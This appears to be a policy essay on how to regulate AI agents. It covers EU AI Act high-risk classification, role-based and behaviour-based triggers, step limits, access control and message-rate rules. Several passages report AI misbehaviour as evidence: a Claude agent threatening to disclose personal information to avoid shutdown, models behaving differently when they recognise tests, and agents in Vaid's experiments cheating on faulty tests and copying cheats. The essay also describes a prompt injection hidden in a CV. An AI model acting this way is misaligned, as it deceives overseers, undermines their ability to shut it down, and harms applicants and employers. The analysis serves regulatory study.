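Confusing these meanings can lead employers to misclassify a hiring assistant, which can remain high-risk under the EU AI Act even when a recruiter makes the final decision. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) states that a human's involvement does not change what the system is for. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that an employer's tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes that decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, limits decisions based solely on automated processing, so a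 genuine decision by a recruiter falls outside it. An employer who adds a recruiter may therefore avoid Article 22 while the assistant remains high-risk under the AI Act.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published a draft of them in May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

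### The EU's high-risk test

The test begins with whether the product is an AI system, meaning it must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Agents do this, but much ordinary office automation does not.

Article 6 then sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that suggests diagnoses from patients' notes. If its purpose makes it a medical device, it has to comply with both the medical device rules and the AI Act.

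The second route depends on Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area, and a system is high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of them. In employment, the listed uses include recruiting people, allocating tasks, monitoring performance and deciding on dismissals. An agent that books meeting rooms for the personnel department does none of these. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can amend it by a formal legal act if certain conditions hold.

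The Act defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The evidence for this purpose is the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The classification therefore depends mainly on the role the provider tells customers the agent will play, and much less on what the agent ends up doing.

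Providers cannot avoid the test by splitting the work among several agents. If one agent sorts CVs, another scores them and a third drafts the shortlist, the European Commission would treat them as a single system, even if one of them would be exempt on its own.

Article 6(3), known as the filter, exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already completed. A human's involvement can be evidence that the agent's own task is small, but adding an approval step is not enough for an exemption. The filter does not apply to any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability. A tool that ranks job applicants will nearly always do this.

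Most of the resulting duties fall on the provider. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep logs, write instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider must register it in an EU database and report serious incidents. The provider assesses its own compliance except in limited circumstances, when the Act requires an outside assessment. The deployer has fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs.

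None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley notes that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also exempts most systems that reached the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. For these older systems, the role-based rule therefore includes a test based on architecture.

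### One design, two jobs

Suppose a company builds an agent from a rented language model, a loop and tools for reading files, writing documents and sending email. It sells one version for taking meeting notes and another for screening CVs. Nannini and colleagues find that under the AI Act the notes version would be subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI and marking synthetic content. The CV version would be subject to all the high-risk duties, even though both versions have the same model, training compute and loop.

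This difference is reasonable if the harm an agent can do depends mostly on what is at stake in its job. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Few people would want a formal safety assessment to prevent these mistakes. A similarly unreliable agent that ranks job applicants could keep people from getting jobs, and they might never learn why.

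The boundary between the two jobs is less clear in practice. A provider might sell the notes agent for use in job interviews. If it only transcribes what people say, it may qualify for the filter as a preparatory tool. One extra sentence in its instructions might be enough to make it also summarise each candidate's strengths. If the managers then choose from the summaries, the agent probably doesn't qualify, because its output materially influences the decision.

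Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation, in which experts could not firmly classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final and three years before the draft guidelines, so the share may now be lower. But Gardhouse and colleagues find similar doubts about agents. An agent that trains a company's own employees might or might not fall under "vocational training". An agent that analyses leases might become high-risk when a lawsuit begins, if its work starts to resemble evaluating evidence for a court.

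These doubts weaken the claim that role-based categories are precise, which Schuett's table listed as one of their strengths. A category such as "recruitment" is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify which of the many tasks around recruitment it includes.

### Duties that follow actions

Nannini and colleagues make the fullest case for looking at an agent's role instead of its architecture. They examine nine kinds of agent, from customer service to healthcare, and observe that most use the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so knowing the design is little help in working out which laws apply. That depends on the field in which the agent works, the actions it takes in the outside world and whose rights those actions affect.

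They find the same pattern in three other EU laws, none of which depends on whether an agent contains a loop. An agent that reads someone's inbox to draft replies has to respect the ePrivacy Directive's rules on confidential communications. The Digital Services Act may apply to an agent that publishes reviews on an online platform. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity applies when an agent can adjust an energy company's control systems.

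On this view, the provider's first task is to inventory the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Adam Leon Smith, a co-author of the paper, writes in his own summary, "Inventory first, classify second." For the hiring assistant, the inventory would include the applicants. They are the people the assistant affects most, but they never chose to use it and may not realise that software wrote to them. A provider who started with the label "HR assistant" could easily overlook them.

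The argument is convincing against architecture-based triggers for these laws, but it supports something broader than a role. An agent might take actions such as sending an email or changing a control system in many different jobs, so an inventory of actions includes some of what the agent does and can reach, as well as what it is for.

### Behaviour that drifts

The paper's most severe conclusion concerns high-risk agents whose behaviour changes after release. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

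Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. An agent that chooses between documented tools, or uses information it has retrieved, needs no new assessment if the provider planned for and tested this behaviour. An agent that keeps training on customers' data may need one if the provider did not plan for that. The hardest case is unintended drift, where an agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or its decisions gradually change because of what it has stored in memory. For example, a hiring assistant might keep notes on which candidates managers liked and slowly begin to favour similar candidates.

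If the provider cannot detect and trace such drift, it cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the agent then fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring, and that nobody may lawfully put it on the EU market as a high-risk system. In April 2026, they described this as the current legal position. Under the Omnibus, the ban will affect new stand-alone systems only from December 2027.

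They suggest that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with a baseline and set a threshold for reassessment. This may not be enough, since they also say that no proven methods yet exist for evaluating drift in systems of several agents. If none exist by December 2027, providers will have to restrict what these agents remember and do, or keep them out of high-risk work.

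The agent's role still determines whether this bar applies. A meeting-notes agent with the same untraceable memory could go on sale, because its job does not trigger the high-risk requirements.

### Agents without a fixed purpose

Gardhouse and colleagues object that classifying agents by intended use works badly. A general agent can plan a holiday, write code and compare job applicants, and its provider cannot know which of these a customer will want. They say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category just by describing a harmless purpose, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent.

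On one view, set out by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a firm that uses a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT defines the tool's intended purpose by deciding on the specific use. The firm may then take on a provider's duties if that use is high-risk. This puts the duties on the firm that knows the use but may know little about how the model works.

The draft guidelines put more responsibility on the original provider. If its materials present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, even if the provider added a bare disclaimer. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the clarity. But this reduces one error by increasing another, because a general assistant that nearly all customers use for travel and email could end up with duties meant for systems used in recruitment and policing.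 Nannini and colleagues advise makers of general agent platforms either to restrict what customers may do, through contracts and technical measures, or to build for the strictest duties they can foresee. Most will probably choose restrictions because they cost less.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that new tools can make an agent more dangerous without adding to its duties. Suppose the provider of the notes agent lets it email clients, then change customer records, then issue refunds. Each change lets it do more damage, but its purpose is still to record meetings and follow up on them, which is not on the Annex III list. Nannini and colleagues examined nine kinds of agent, and their findings support this objection. An accounting agent that can trigger bank payments is not high-risk unless it also does something on the list, such as judging people's creditworthiness. Coding agents that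 can run and deploy software are not high-risk by default either.

Nannini and colleagues could reply that new tools do bring new duties, but under other laws. For example, an agent that gains access to email comes under the ePrivacy Directive. This answers the objection for privacy and some kinds of security, but not for safety in general. They acknowledge that if an agent is not high-risk and not part of a physical product, EU law does not require in advance that its normal operation be safe for people. So Gardhouse and colleagues are right about safety, the most important part of the problem.

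The legal roles that the Act assigns to firms leave a similar gap. A deployer chooses an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, but the only duties the Act gives deployers regarding performance are monitoring and logging. A company that makes a tool for other firms' agents may be neither a provider nor a deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act then relies mainly on contracts between that company and the agent's provider.

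Some dangers have little to do with an agent's job. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude had access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A list of sensitive uses would probably not have included this agent. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that tendencies such as deception arise during training, and that users can rarely detect them or do much about them. A rule based on use applies after those tendencies have formed, and leaves part of the burden with users, whom the agent may harm.

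### When a role covers too much

Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025, had the opposite fault. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking, healthcare and education, or to opportunities such as jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan count at least a dozen states with proposals based on the same framework.

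This resembles Annex III, but the definition of "decision" made it much wider. A decision was anything that could have a material effect on access or terms, including the small choices that lead up to a final one. The bill could therefore have covered a job advertisement on social media. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could even have covered an employer who used a language model to draft the job description, if the model meaningfully changed the text.

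Their example is a small business placing the advertisement, but by their own account the bill did not cover users that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small. A larger employer would not have been exempt. The result is also less strange than it first seems, because an algorithm that shows a job only to young men can exclude others before anyone applies. Annex III lists targeted job advertisements among its recruitment uses. However, the EU rule applies to systems whose providers intend them for recruitment, and it places most of the duties on those providers. The Texas bill could have required an employer to assess a social media algorithm that it did not build and could not inspect.

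Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that such duties would discourage firms from using AI and move decisions about it to senior management. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that new technologies bring economic benefits mostly by spreading widely, and that they spread best when many people can experiment. This is plausible, but Texas never enacted the bill, so nobody has measured its effects.

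Limiting the rule to final decisions would create a different problem by leaving out tools that strongly influence those decisions. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, an AI tool rejects 950 of them, and a recruiter picks one of the remaining 50. The rule would not cover the tool, because the recruiter makes the final decision. The Commission's phrase "materially influence" would cover it and leave out a tool that only schedules the interviews. That is a better boundary, but authorities will still have to decide case by case how much influence is material.

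### Permissions by job role

Companies already use roles to control access to their software. In role-based access control, an administrator defines roles such as recruiter or payroll clerk, attaches permissions to each, and assigns employees to roles by job. A recruiter can open applications but not salary records. When a recruiter moves to payroll, the administrator changes their role, and their permissions change with it. The system works well because people rarely change jobs and usually hold only one or two roles.

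A company can give an agent a role in the same way. In an example from Nannini and colleagues, an agent that summarises email needs permission to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything. They insist that software outside the model must enforce this limit. If the agent's email tool has no delete function, the agent cannot use that tool to delete a message, whatever the model produces. An instruction such as "do not delete files" gives much weaker protection, because the model may not follow it and an attacker may be able to override it.

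Fixed roles become a problem when an agent changes tasks many times an hour. An office agent might shortlist applicants, pay an invoice and restart a server within ten minutes. If the administrator gives it the roles for all three tasks, it can reach the company's bank account while it reads CVs from strangers, but if it has only one role, it cannot do the other two tasks. Nannini and colleagues point out that a single agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud computing and payments at once, and think that access systems built around fixed policies and human logins cannot manage such access.

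Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to email the other applicants' files to an outside address. The agent's role allows it to read applications and to send email, so a check of its role finds nothing wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that current defences do not prevent this kind of harm, which an agent causes using only permissions it legitimately has.

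An agent can also use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a junior employee who isn't allowed to see salary records could ask for them from an agent that has access. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. To prevent it, the company has to allow each action only if both the agent's role and the requester's own permissions allow it.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that an agent receive credentials only for the action it is about to take, and that the software authorise each tool call separately. This would keep the agent out of the bank account while it screens CVs. But the software then has to know which task the agent is doing. If it relies on the model to declare the task, an attacker who can mislead the model can also obtain the permissions. A safer design would take the task from the user's original request and check each proposed action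 against it.

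## Can controls depend on how an agent behaves?

Checking each action against the user's original request takes into account both an agent's role and its behaviour. A behaviour-based trigger relies on behaviour alone. This is appealing because harm comes from actions. An applicant loses a job because an assistant scored her unfairly, regardless of which model it runs on or what its maker calls it. But someone has to observe the behaviour early enough for the control to help.

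### Before release, during use and after harm

Controls can depend on an agent's behaviour at three points. Before release, a tester could give the hiring assistant pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and the law could forbid its sale if the scores differ too much. While the assistant runs, software could count the rejections it sends and pause it after fifty until a recruiter has looked at them. After the assistant has caused harm, a rejected applicant could sue.

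Testing can prevent harm, but testers only see a sample of what an agent will do. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, there is a 61 percent chance that 500 test runs will miss it. An employer who then uses the agent to screen 20,000 applicants should expect the harmful behavior about 20 times. Tests can also cause damage. During one test, Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies' systems.

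Limits enforced during use can address an agent's actual behaviour, but only if software can recognise that behaviour as it happens. Software can easily count rejections, but unfair ones are hard to recognise because unfairness often shows only when someone compares hundreds of decisions.

Liability can be based on the harm itself rather than on a proxy, but it applies only after the harm has happened. California's SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages from developers whose failure to meet their duties caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A developer might not have the money, and payment would not undo the deaths. Liability works better for smaller harms, if the victims find out about them.

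### Verbs instead of nouns

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that the law should regulate behaviour wherever possible because no definition of a robot will last. They suggest there may be no right definition to find, since the technologies are so varied and change so quickly that even a careful definition soon covers too much or too little, or becomes irrelevant.

Their examples include a 1980s American cybersecurity law that protected "federal interest computers". Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019) repeats their observation that a surprising number of refrigerators now technically qualify. They also warn that California, in trying to stop influence campaigns on social media, defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might count as one. American vehicle safety standards are too narrow because they presume that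 drivers are human, which could keep self-driving cars off the road even if they drive better than people.

Legislators still write definitions like these. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* describes a 2026 bill, the GUARD Act, that would have intelligence agencies assess the security risks of certain robots that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs". The definition excludes a robot with six legs, even though the extra legs don't make it more secure.

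Casey and Lemley's advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns". The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which Congress passed to stop software from buying up concert tickets for resale, roughly follows this approach. According to Insurance Journal, it restricted attempts to get around captchas and similar protections on ticketing sites and did not try to define a "scalper bot". A reseller cannot avoid such a law just by renaming or rebuilding the software.

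Controls based on behavior work best when the conduct would be wrong whoever did it. Many controls on agents instead restrict conduct that is acceptable from a person. A legislature might want agents to get a person's approval before making payments, but it can't impose the same duty on everyone who pays a bill, so it has to define "agent". It also has to define the behavior it wants to control. Most people would agree on what it means to get around a captcha, but not on what it means for an agent to "deceive" someone or "act autonomously".

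Casey and Lemley accept that the law sometimes has to distinguish robots from other things. They would identify robots case by case, using six functional criteria, and think courts are better placed than legislatures to do this. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary. This makes the law more flexible but somewhat less certain, because a developer might not know whether its hiring assistant counts as a robot until someone sues.

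### Limiting the number of steps

Osogami proposes a behaviour-based trigger to address the danger that an advanced agent might cause a global catastrophe. It would be too late to act once an agent had caused one, so Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement.

Researchers who study safe agents usually judge an action by the state of the world in which the agent takes it. Osogami thinks this is impractical for catastrophic risks, because nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list the features that would warn of disaster. But developers know which actions an agent can take, since they supply its tools, and software can record each action. Osogami therefore proposes looking only at the sequence of actions, and assumes that the agent starts from some normal situation.

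Each permitted action should be harmless on its own in normal conditions. A short sequence of harmless actions is still much like a single action, but a sequence of thousands or millions that an agent has chosen to reach a goal might not be. Osogami calls a sequence "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions are strongly acceptable, agents may take T actions in a row. After T actions, they must either stop or continue under a person's careful supervision.

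In the formal version, z is a sequence and g(z) is an unknown risk score, scaled so that z is acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. The distance d(z, z′) says how different two sequences are, and in the simplest case it is the difference in their lengths. Osogami assumes that similar sequences have similar risks:

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

Suppose that a sequence z₀ is known to be safe by a margin of ε, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε. For any sequence z within a distance of ε from z₀,

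g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

so z is acceptable too. A government that adopted this approach would have to decide which sequences it already regards as strongly acceptable, how to measure distance and how large ε should be.

Osogami gives the example of sequences of up to 1,000 actions, with distance measured by length and ε = 1. An office agent could then take 1,001 actions before a person had to step in. The regulator could not immediately repeat the argument to reach 1,002, because a score of at most −1 for 1,000 actions guarantees only a score of at most 0 for 1,001, which leaves no margin for another increase. To raise the limit again, the regulator would need new evidence, which Osogami would gather by letting agents run at the new limit for a while and watching for problems.

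If each of these trial periods lasted a month, reaching 2,000 actions would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Setting ε at 100 would cut this to ten months, but the regulator would need evidence of a margin a hundred times larger at every stage. Osogami says the intention is to slow the growth of autonomy.

The evidence is a bigger problem than the pace. An agent with ten possible actions has a million possible sequences of six actions, and 10^1000 sequences of a thousand. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of these, so most of the evidence will concern sequences that earlier agents happened to choose. Osogami wants the limit to apply however an agent was developed, but a more capable model may choose quite different sequences, so evidence about one model's behaviour may not hold for the next.

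The formal argument also fails if one action can cause a catastrophe. Osogami acknowledges this and would deny agents any such action, such as launching a nuclear weapon. This is harder with general tools. A tool that runs commands can list the files in a folder or delete a company's database in a single call. Osogami answers that an agent is not ready for release if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out many of today's programming agents, unless their permissions were narrow enough to make every command harmless.

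The length of a sequence matters much less for ordinary harms. The hiring assistant can send an unfair rejection in one action, so a limit of 1,000 would not prevent it. Osogami describes the limit as a baseline for existential risk, to be used with other measures, and doesn't offer it as a remedy for harms like this.

People can also disagree about what counts as a step. Osogami suggests counting actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, but not producing single words or updating an agent's internal notes. But if the assistant handles 200 applications, the number of actions depends on how the developer builds its tools, even when the applicants get the same emails. It takes 600 actions if reading, scoring and answering each application are separate tool calls, 200 if one tool does all three, and one if a tool processes the whole batch.

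Under the proposal, developers or deployers would submit the list of permitted actions, the limit, how actions count towards it, and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami expects them to define actions in ways that let their agents do useful work. This aim would tempt them to combine several steps into one action. A regulator could reduce the temptation by defining the unit itself and counting effects, such as emails sent or records changed. It would also have to decide what restarts the count. If clicking "continue" is enough, an employee could let an agent take 10,000 actions under a limit of 1,000 by clicking nine times.

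Companies increasingly divide work among agents, which creates another way to get around the limit. Ten agents that take 1,000 actions each could complete a task that requires 10,000. Osogami would therefore count their actions together, using a graph that shows which agents' results fed into other agents' work, and would extend the limit from N−1 actions to N as before. A central program that hands out the tasks could keep this count. Without such a program, the agents would have to report their actions to each other.

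Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident. An employer's hiring assistant might exchange dozens of emails with an applicant's own agent, although neither side knows how the other's agent works. A limit that counts their actions separately misses what they do jointly, but counting them together requires somebody to share the records, and the graph could soon include a large number of other agents on the internet.

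### Messages per second

Financial regulators already count automated actions. High-frequency traders use software to send and cancel orders very quickly, and EU law places extra duties on them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) classifies a firm's message rate as high if the firm sends on average at least 2 messages per second about any single financial instrument on a trading venue, or at least 4 per second about all instruments on that venue. The British version, kept after Brexit, uses the same figures.

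A firm that sends 1.5 messages per second about each of three shares on one exchange is below the first threshold but above the second, because it sends 4.5 messages per second in total. A firm that sends 2 messages per second sends 61,200 over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day.

The FCA Handbook's definition of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* has two conditions besides the message rate. The firm must have infrastructure intended to minimise delay, such as a computer housed next to the exchange's own, and its system must start, generate, route or execute individual orders without human intervention. A firm must meet all three conditions, so the rule combines behaviour with architecture and the part left to a human. A firm that sends 10 messages per second over an ordinary connection is outside the category. But a high-frequency trader that switched to an ordinary connection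 would lose much of the speed it was paying for, so the infrastructure condition is probably harder to escape than one based on a name or a description.

The regulation handles two of the problems with Osogami's limit fairly well. It settles what counts as a step by counting messages, which are orders, quotes and cancellations, and by specifying which ones to include. Only messages about instruments with a liquid market count, and brokers who give clients direct access to an exchange leave out those clients' messages. Firms normally count only messages for trades on their own account, but they must include others if they have arranged their trading to avoid having it classed as own-account trading. Firms can also get the figures from an outside source, because trading venues must provide monthly estimates on request, based on the previous twelve months. Most agents have no equivalent of an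 exchange that records everything they do, though an email or payment service could record what they do through it.

However, a program can send messages in a large burst and still have a low average rate. If it sends 50,000 messages about one share in ten minutes, then nothing for the rest of the day, it averages 1.6 per second and stays below the threshold. Splitting work is a problem here too, because the regulation's wording appears to count messages separately for each venue. A firm could therefore send 3 messages per second on each of two exchanges, spread over several shares, without reaching either threshold.

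The rate of two messages per second is a proxy for harm and is not harmful in itself. Training compute is also a proxy, but the message rate measures conduct. A rule based on that rate also covers agents that the AI Act's list of sensitive jobs leaves out. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes that AI-based trading is not a high-risk use under the Act.

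Even with a precise threshold, regulators still have to decide how to supervise the firms above it. In February 2026 the EU's financial markets regulator published guidance on algorithmic trading because national authorities had diverged on matters such as testing and pre-trade controls (ESMA, 2026). Linklaters reports a warning that small changes can add up to a large, untested change in a model's output. This warning also applies to Osogami's gradual extensions.

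### Does behaviour stay the same?

All of this assumes that an agent's past behaviour is a reasonable guide to what it will do next. Anthropic's 2025 vending machine trials give some reason for doubt. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the company first had Claude run a small machine in its office for about a month, with the job of choosing the stock, setting the prices and making a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to anyone who asked, and lost money. At one point it wrote that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

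Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then ran the loss-making machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. A regulator who had watched only the second office trial would have rated the system much too highly. The trials show that a good record in one place may not carry over to different users. But they were single trials without a control group, and people deliberately talked the agent into bad deals, so they don't show how often behaviour changes between workplaces.

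An agent may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Cohen rejected testing for long-term planning agents because of this danger. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Osogami compares such behaviour with behaviour in job interviews and product tests, citing the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Osogami adds that an agent could simply behave well until a date by which its developer is sure to have released it.

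A model that recognises a test may not exploit it, but if it does, the misbehaviour seen in testing could be far below the real rate. For example, an agent might misbehave in 10 percent of real runs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1 percent of their runs, and a control triggered by a rate above 5 percent would not apply.

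The most detailed evidence that behaviour depends on surroundings comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer that the test required.

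Agents working alone, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents running the same model in teams of 4 and 16, where each could open a file showing what its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid did not randomly assign which agents saw a cheat, so differences between the problems might explain part of the gap. But in a later experiment Vaid planted an accepted cheat in the file, and 81 of 84 agents copied the approach.

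Even one sentence in the instructions affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when the instructions lacked this sentence and the file was empty.

Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file, with 78 agents for each figure in the table.

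| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. An architecture-based rule that covers any language model run in a loop would treat Claude and luna alike, but a behavioural test would distinguish them. But the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than one of OpenAI's models.

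Catching the cheats did not stop all agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. In a separate experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better when the cheat had no label. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent when the file showed the cheat as accepted.

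Cheating also spread through large groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. No label showed whether a submission had been accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

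How long the effect lasts is less clear. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, and in the large networks every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Clearing an agent's context between tasks may therefore remove much of the habit.

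All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat, so the 94 percent is not an estimate of how often agents cheat at work. But it does show that testing an agent alone can be very misleading. A law that exempted agents with a cheating rate below 10 percent would exempt luna, which had a rate of 7 percent on its own, and a deployer could then put it in a team where nearly every copy cheats. Vaid recommends that tests let agents see the graded work of other agents. That would help with this weakness, but a regulator can't test every combination of teammates, instructions and users. Behaviour-based controls that rely on tests before release therefore also need some monitoring after release.

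### The incentive not to look

A rule based on dangerous behaviour only works if somebody looks for that behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a rule gives developers a reason not to look. They add that it would discourage developers from disclosing what they find. They argue that this would be particularly harmful now because the public depends on the large developers for most of what it knows about the risks of advanced AI.

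Ball and Ramakrishnan give two further reasons to avoid such triggers. The first is that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. For example, some experiments suggest that models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers dispute whether this predicts how models behave in ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to help answer these questions, so they think it would be unwise to make whether it applies depend on the answers. The second reason is that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply regulation to developers that spend heavily on AI research.

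One possible response is to fine developers that don't test for a dangerous property their model turns out to have. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model has the property. Testing costs $1 million, and complying with the regulation if the test is positive costs another $10 million, so the expected cost of testing is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = $4 million. If the developer doesn't test and the model has the property, there is a 20 percent chance that the authorities find out and impose a fine F. The expected cost of not testing is 0.3 × 0.2 × F, so the fine has to exceed about $67 million before testing is cheaper. Even a large fine does little to encourage testing if the authorities are unlikely to find out. If their chance of finding out is only 2 percent, the fine has to exceed about $667 million.

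Ordinary liability can discourage developers from testing their systems. If a court treats a developer that knew about a danger more harshly than one that never looked, a developer that tests creates evidence against itself. A legislature could reduce this disincentive by lowering penalties for developers that report a problem themselves and fix it promptly.

A more direct answer is to use one trigger for testing and another for stricter controls. The law could require every developer above a training-compute threshold, or every provider of hiring tools, to test for deception or unfairness, and impose further controls only on those whose products fail. Developers could still test poorly, and Vaid's results suggest that testing each agent alone would be an easy way to do so. The regulator would therefore have to specify the test conditions or have someone other than the developer run the test.

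The objection is weaker against limits enforced during use. An exchange records a trader's messages whether or not the trader wants to know the number, and an email service could count an agent's messages in the same way. But records kept by outsiders like these show only simple conduct. A count of emails can show that the hiring assistant sent 900 rejections on a Sunday night, but someone has to read them to find out whether they were fair.

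## What happens when a wrapper changes the category?

A company can turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the model, because the loop, tools and permissions are all part of the wrapper. This company is often not the one that trained the model, so a product can move between regulatory categories after the model's developer has finished its work. Whether a rule then applies depends on what triggers the rule.

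### One model, four changes

Suppose a retailer downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run. The developer trained it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. At first the model only answers employees' questions about company policy.

The retailer's programmers add a loop that returns each draft to the model for correction. Next they add a search tool, and the wrapper runs the web searches that the model requests. They then let the product write to the personnel database, so employees can update their addresses by asking. Finally they add a second model to review each update before the wrapper saves it.

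| Change | Rule based on training compute | Rule based on a loop that runs commands | Rule based on role | Rule based on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop for correcting drafts | No effect | No effect, since the loop runs no commands | No effect | Little effect, since the product takes no outside actions |
| Search tool | No effect | Starts to apply | No effect | A limit on steps starts to count |
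| Write access to the database | No effect | Already applies | No effect while the job is updating addresses | A limit on altered records starts to count |
| Second model | No effect if each model counts separately | Already applies | No effect | Earlier tests no longer describe the product |

The agent's role could change even if its code stays the same. If managers start asking it to mark job applicants as rejected, it is doing recruitment work.

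Write access adds most to the damage the agent could do, because a single bad command might overwrite every employee's record. Yet no rule in the table moves the product into a new category when the agent gains write access. A limit on the number of altered records comes closest, but it would have to block a command that exceeds the limit before the database runs it.

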